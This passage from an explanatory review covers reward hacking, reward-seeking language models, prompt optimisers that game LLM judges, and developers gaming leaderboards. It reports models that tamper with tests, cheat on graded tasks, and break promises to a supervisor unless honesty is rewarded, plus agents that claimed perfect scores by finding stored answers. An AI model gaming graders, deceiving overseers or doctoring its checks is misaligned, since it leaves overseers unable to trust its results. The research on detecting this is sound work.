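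This is reassuring about those two models, and a developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward. But the safe case also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues accept is probably false in practice.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in 2022 how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model learns to score higher on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

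True quality rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the drift, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two formulas. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty.) By the first formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. By the second, it is back where it started at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

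The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question. It then correctly predicted the results for 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve to existing data.

Larger reward models and more data both helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation and didn't game the reward model noticeably more. The drift penalty made training stop at a smaller drift, but quality at any given drift was the same with or without it, so stopping early would have worked just as well. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

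Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because quality would then never fall. Heavy-tailed errors might, but an error that grows with something the model can change is a simpler explanation. Suppose an answer with $x$ units of detail has quality $2x-x^2$, which rises until $x=1$ and then falls. If the reward model adds 1 point to this for each unit of detail, the score is $3x-x^2$. A model that starts at $x=0$ and is trained to maximise the score passes the best answer at $x=1$, where quality is 1, and stops at $x=1.5$, where quality is 0.75. If the reward model adds 3 points per unit instead, the model stops at $x=2.5$, where quality is −1.25, lower than at the start.

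The coefficients come from experiments with GPT-3 models and an artificial judge, so we can infer little from them about current systems. But Wolf and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in 2025, in the first round of their experiments with refreshed reward models.

### Do models come to represent their grader?

A language model trained this way needn't know that a reward model exists. It may just have habits that scored well. By contrast, a Contestant in the theory of strategic classification looks at the scorer and changes its submission when the scorer changes. A model that has learned what graders are, and acts on what it believes they reward, would be much closer to that Contestant.

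Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect by ordinary testing because a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer behave the same way if the grader rewards what the developer wants.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences. The measure is

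$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has the feature $f$. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference doesn't work, because a model may infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, since models sometimes recognise the test.

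Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

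They then ran the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either kept the promise or broke it to complete the task. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
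|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promises, even though leadership supposedly preferred a finished task. That is arguably more worrying than the 87%, because a developer who saw only the honest behaviour would have no reason to suspect anything. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar widening between the checkpoints.

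The method also picked out models that already cheated. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with their tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points for the original to 15 for the cheating version.

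Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so at least that model was using the representation.

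It is unclear how general this is. The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. Højmark and colleagues say they had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the measurement was reliable, so a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't work.

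Models may also seek reward only in situations that look graded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests, except when the prompt said that the model would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

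### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the spread of a trait with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $w$ the answer's new probability divided by its old one. If each answer's trait score stays the same, the average trait level $T$ changes in one training step by

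$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(w,s)$$

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each training step makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share rises to 13.5% after one step and 76% after ten. A trait can spread this way without causing success, as long as it occurs more often in successful attempts, so a useless trait can spread along with a useful one.

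The equation is harder to apply to something inside the model, such as a representation of the grader. That representation may also change between checkpoints, which adds a second term that is hard to interpret.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressures produce unwanted traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of training against the traits themselves.

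More diverse training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. *Physics of RL* argues this using a toy model. For example, suppose that a successful strategy's odds grow by a factor of 1.4 each time the model uses it in training. Over 20 rounds divided evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind helps in two rounds, so its odds roughly double. Working out what the grader wants helps in all 20, so its odds grow about 840 times. With only one kind of task, both would grow equally. This relies on the strong assumption that the reasoning carries over fully from one kind of task to another.

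High reward also doesn't show that a model wants reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could equally favour several other motives that produce the same behaviour. A model might please its grader only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues' measure would count that as reward-seeking too, as long as the model thinks a grader is present.

### Optimisers attached to judges

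A system can also game a learned scorer without changing a model's parameters. Some companies now run prompt optimisers, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions. The optimiser keeps the version that a third model, the judge, scores highest. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* on several months of running these optimisers in production, mostly to review contracts and check legal compliance.

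In one case, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defects in the documents. The optimiser had changed only the wording of the explanations, and it had not been told what the judge would approve.

Other gains came from faults in the labels and software used with the judge. A data error had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the instructions to match the labels. In another loop, which tuned a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. This made the judge's output unreadable, and the software silently filled in a score of 3 out of 5 each time. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken version as the winner.

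The selection effect applies here too. Several of Wahi's test sets had only 17 cases. If 20 versions of a prompt each had a 70% chance of passing each case, independently, the highest-scoring one would pass about 89% of the cases on average, even though all 20 are equally good.

Four rounds of rewriting the code-quality judge's instructions produced no lasting gain in exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking for the reasoning before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi treats this change as the only reliable improvement, but the judge matched the reference scores on 28 of 54 code directories, compared with 25 under the original instructions. A language model also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

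Wahi lets fixed, mechanical checks overrule the judge. For example, they limit how much the optimiser can change at once and confirm that the software can still read the output. Over roughly 50 rounds, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. The test sets also include cases that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. An impossible case included by accident had already exposed agents that reported 100% by finding stored answers. The same system scored 68.1% without access to those answers.

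Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the optimiser. On the largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which Wahi offers as evidence of real improvement. But the 10.5-point rise is only two more passes, and rerunning a test could change that number by one. The hidden cases also can't show whether the optimiser has learned to game the judge, because the same judge scores them.

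## How do developers respond to the benchmarks and judges that rank their models?

Unlike loan applicants or web publishers, AI developers have large budgets and can run private tests before submitting anything. They can also game a benchmark without cheating, because most language model benchmarks supply only the test questions and let developers choose their training data. A developer can train on similar questions in the same format, which can raise the score a lot without making the model much more capable in general.

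*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats competition on a benchmark as a game. Each developer has a model with an underlying quality and chooses how much benchmark-specific training to add. The developer's payoff is the reward for its place on the leaderboard minus the cost of that training. The paper proves that under current benchmarks this game generally has no pure Nash equilibrium. A developer just behind a rival can gain a whole place with a little more training, much as publishers overtake each other with tiny edits. When an equilibrium does exist, the leaderboard ranks the models by underlying quality.

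One remedy is "tune-before-test", in which the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same small amount of benchmark data before testing it. More training of the same kind then adds very little. In one case study, with 3,000 training steps by the evaluator, a developer would need at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. But the study used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which differ much more than neighbours at the top of a leaderboard usually do. The evaluator also needs to be able to train the submitted models, which companies that keep their models secret may not allow.

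Competition between developers is more stable when small improvements bring small rewards. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) modelled developers competing on average win rate across several capabilities, and proved that an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. In leaderboard data, developers improved more in categories where they lagged, but kept their strengths. Their theoretical model assumes that all investment produces real capability, so it describes how developers specialise and leaves out gaming.

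### What a hidden test can achieve

An evaluator can only test the tasks it has thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask how an evaluator could get a developer to improve on other tasks too. In their setup, the developer may know of important tasks that the evaluator doesn't, for example from its own private benchmarks, but it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator runs the test.

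If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues proved that for any such list, there is some set of socially important tasks on which the resulting model falls short of the best possible one. This is a worst-case result, and training for the list can also improve performance on other tasks, as it did for the careful programmer whose work was easy to maintain.

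The evaluator can instead keep its tasks hidden and draw one at random. The developer's best response is then to maximise its average performance over all the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If $\mu$ is the real importance of each task and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about the draw, the loss in true quality is at most

$$4B\cdot\text{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

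where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and TV is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Improving on the whole task distribution is therefore a best response when the developer expects the test to reflect what really matters.

Suppose coding, maths, translation and medical advice are equally important, but the evaluator can test only coding and maths. The developer divides one unit of effort among the four, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it.

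| Test | What the developer expects | Effort on coding and maths | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Coding and maths | 100% | 0.35 |
| Hidden | All four, equally likely | 50% | 0.50 |
| Hidden | Coding and maths 40% each, the others 10% each | 94% | 0.43 |
| Hidden | Only coding and maths | 100% | 0.35 |

In the second row, the developer works on translation and medical advice even though the evaluator can't test either. The whole benefit comes from the developer overestimating the evaluator, so it disappears once the developer learns how little the evaluator can test. The guarantee is also weak. In the third row, TV is 0.3, so the formula allows a loss of up to 1.2, even though no loss can exceed 1 and the actual loss is 0.07.

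Developers learn which tasks are tested because evaluators repeat their tests. If each round reveals $k$ tasks, the theorem limits the loss after $t$ rounds to $4B\,kt/(kt+|F|)$, where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. This limit holds only if the developer's initial belief carries as much weight as $|F|$ observed tasks. Truong and colleagues specify an initial belief with the weight of only one observed task, so a developer who held it could start specialising after a single round. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on this weight, is for the evaluator to use complaints and audits to find the kinds of task it has been missing and add them.

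A simulation of the game drew eight underlying skills and a pool of 400 tasks from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills, so it could use only 90 of the tasks. Publishing more of those 90 didn't help. With a hidden test, a developer who knew about nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds, the total loss varied by a factor of about 90 depending on how many tasks the evaluator revealed and how quickly it corrected its gaps. The loss was greatest when it revealed many and corrected slowly. The simulated developers were designed to follow the theory, so we still don't know whether a real company facing a hidden test would train more broadly or just guess what is in it.

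### When the judge helps to build the system

A developer can also put the scorer inside its own product. The computer scientist Laura Dietz calls the resulting problem circularity, and the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how it develops. Researchers first find that a language-model judge agrees with people. Developers then find that it also works well as a component, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Once many systems contain the judge, they score higher partly because their outputs match its judgments, and the original check against people no longer applies.

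Suppose two search systems each return one document for each of 100 questions, and a judge accepts 90% of relevant documents and 20% of irrelevant ones. System A returns 80 relevant documents and system B returns 60, so the judge accepts 76 of A's documents and 62 of B's, and ranks the systems correctly. B's developer then builds the same judge into B, so that B returns its second choice whenever the judge rejects its first. The second choice is also relevant 60% of the time.

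| System | Relevant documents | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 |
| B, original | 60 | 62 |
| B, with the judge inside | 77 | 86 |

B has improved greatly, and its developer was right to make the change. B is still worse than A, but the judge now scores it 10 points above A.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a judge called Umbrela agrees with people when search systems use its grades to order their results. For the 60 best systems from a 2024 research competition, Umbrela and human assessors initially disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs. The researchers then reordered every system's results using Umbrela's grades. People rated the reordered results higher, but the disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Among the top 20 systems it was about 28%, judging by the published rank correlation. Twelve systems scored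 above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

This was an extreme test, because every system used exactly the grades that would later score it. A developer who has only a similar judge should gain less. But one of the original systems that contained a language-model evaluator scored 0.81 under Umbrela's grades and 0.63 under human grades.

The usual safeguards are to combine several judges, vary their instructions or hide the labels. The New Hampshire article argues that developers can train against any of these, because they can run whatever an evaluator can run, and that only fresh human judgments avoid this problem. That seems right about fresh judgments, since developers can't copy in advance a person's verdict on an answer the person hasn't seen yet. But they can still imitate people by training a reward model on human preferences.

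In 2024, researchers showed that a program could win on automatic benchmarks by giving every question the same uninformative answer, written to confuse the judge, though anyone who read the answers would have noticed. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) notes that more recent work on attacks has shifted towards how judges evaluate citations. The bigger change is that developers now build judges into good systems for legitimate reasons. This can inflate a score without any trick, and reading a few answers won't reveal it.

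### Choosing the best of many private versions

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has people, rather than automatic judges, choose between two anonymous answers. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's leaderboard for images. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the Llama 4 version that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released.

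As in best-of-$n$ sampling, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The size of this effect on Arena can be estimated from the standard error of a model's score. Against equally strong opponents, each vote is like a coin toss, so the standard error of the win rate after $V$ votes is $0.5/\sqrt V$. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale. The standard error of the score is therefore about $347/\sqrt V$, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that LMArena (2025) sets for listing a model.

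| Equally good versions tested | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. By one calculation, two identical models would differ by those 17 points about a quarter of the time. Their simulations suggest much larger gains from submitting several versions, but the paper reports these inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

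The organisers of Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. The organisers have the better argument about noise, because gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the versions.

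Developers do test such versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. If most of that gap reflects a real difference between the versions rather than chance, new votes won't remove it. Arena's organisers think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether the result is improvement or gaming depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as everyone else, which neither Singh and colleagues nor the organisers measured.

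Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues privately tested three versions of a model instead of one, the share of Arena's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's organisers object that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and is judged by a language model, so the same data might help less on Arena itself.

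Developers can also submit near-copies openly. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this benefits the developer under Arena's ranking method when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning and there are enough models and votes. For example, if ten developers submit one equally good model each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's published scores, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy.

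Their solution is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. With the two identical models above, the developer has to guess which will do better. If it ranks the lucky one first, its best score is 1,069. If it ranks the other first, both models get 1,052. On average, this is no better than submitting one model. But a developer may have reason to lie about the order, because an unlucky score for its best model also lowers the score of a smaller model competing on a different leaderboard.

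### Limiting what developers can learn

Hidden questions, submission limits and rotating questions all restrict how much a developer can learn by querying the benchmark.

Luck inflates the top score on a benchmark even when its questions are hidden to stop developers from training on the answers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 percentage points too high because it was the highest of 173 scores. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, less than the estimated bias.

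There is little direct evidence on how well hiding test data works. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that hiding the test data made no clear difference to whether the top models became indistinguishable. Only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Top models can also become indistinguishable because they have all mastered the task.

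Only strict submission limits do much to reduce the gain from luck. Cutting the number of versions from 50 to 27 reduces the average gain by only 11%, while cutting it from 27 to 3 reduces it by 58%. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three private versions at a time. LMArena's September 2025 policy sets no such limit, but it marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. If luck is the only concern, this works better than a limit, because the new votes weren't used to choose the version.

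Limits on submissions matter more when a developer can learn from each result. Suppose a benchmark with 500 hidden yes/no questions accepts lists of answers and reports exact scores. As with a linear scorer, a developer can submit one list, then change one answer at a time, and know every correct answer after 501 submissions. With ten submissions, the developer learns only nine. The evaluator can also round the scores to hide the effect of a single answer, which is worth only 0.2 percentage points, or run the models itself so that developers don't control individual answers.

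No submission limit covers what developers do on their own computers. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied a leaderboard for embedding models that lets developers choose their own prompts. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and its rivals kept their default prompts. If the questions are public, developers can choose the best prompt without making any official submissions.

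Rotating the questions makes memorised answers useless but makes each round's scores noisier. An evaluator who splits 500 questions into five monthly tests of 100 more than doubles the standard error of each score. Developers still learn what kind of question to expect, so in Truong and colleagues' model, new questions of the same kind don't stop them from specialising. To prevent that, the evaluator has to add new kinds of task, which is slow. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.
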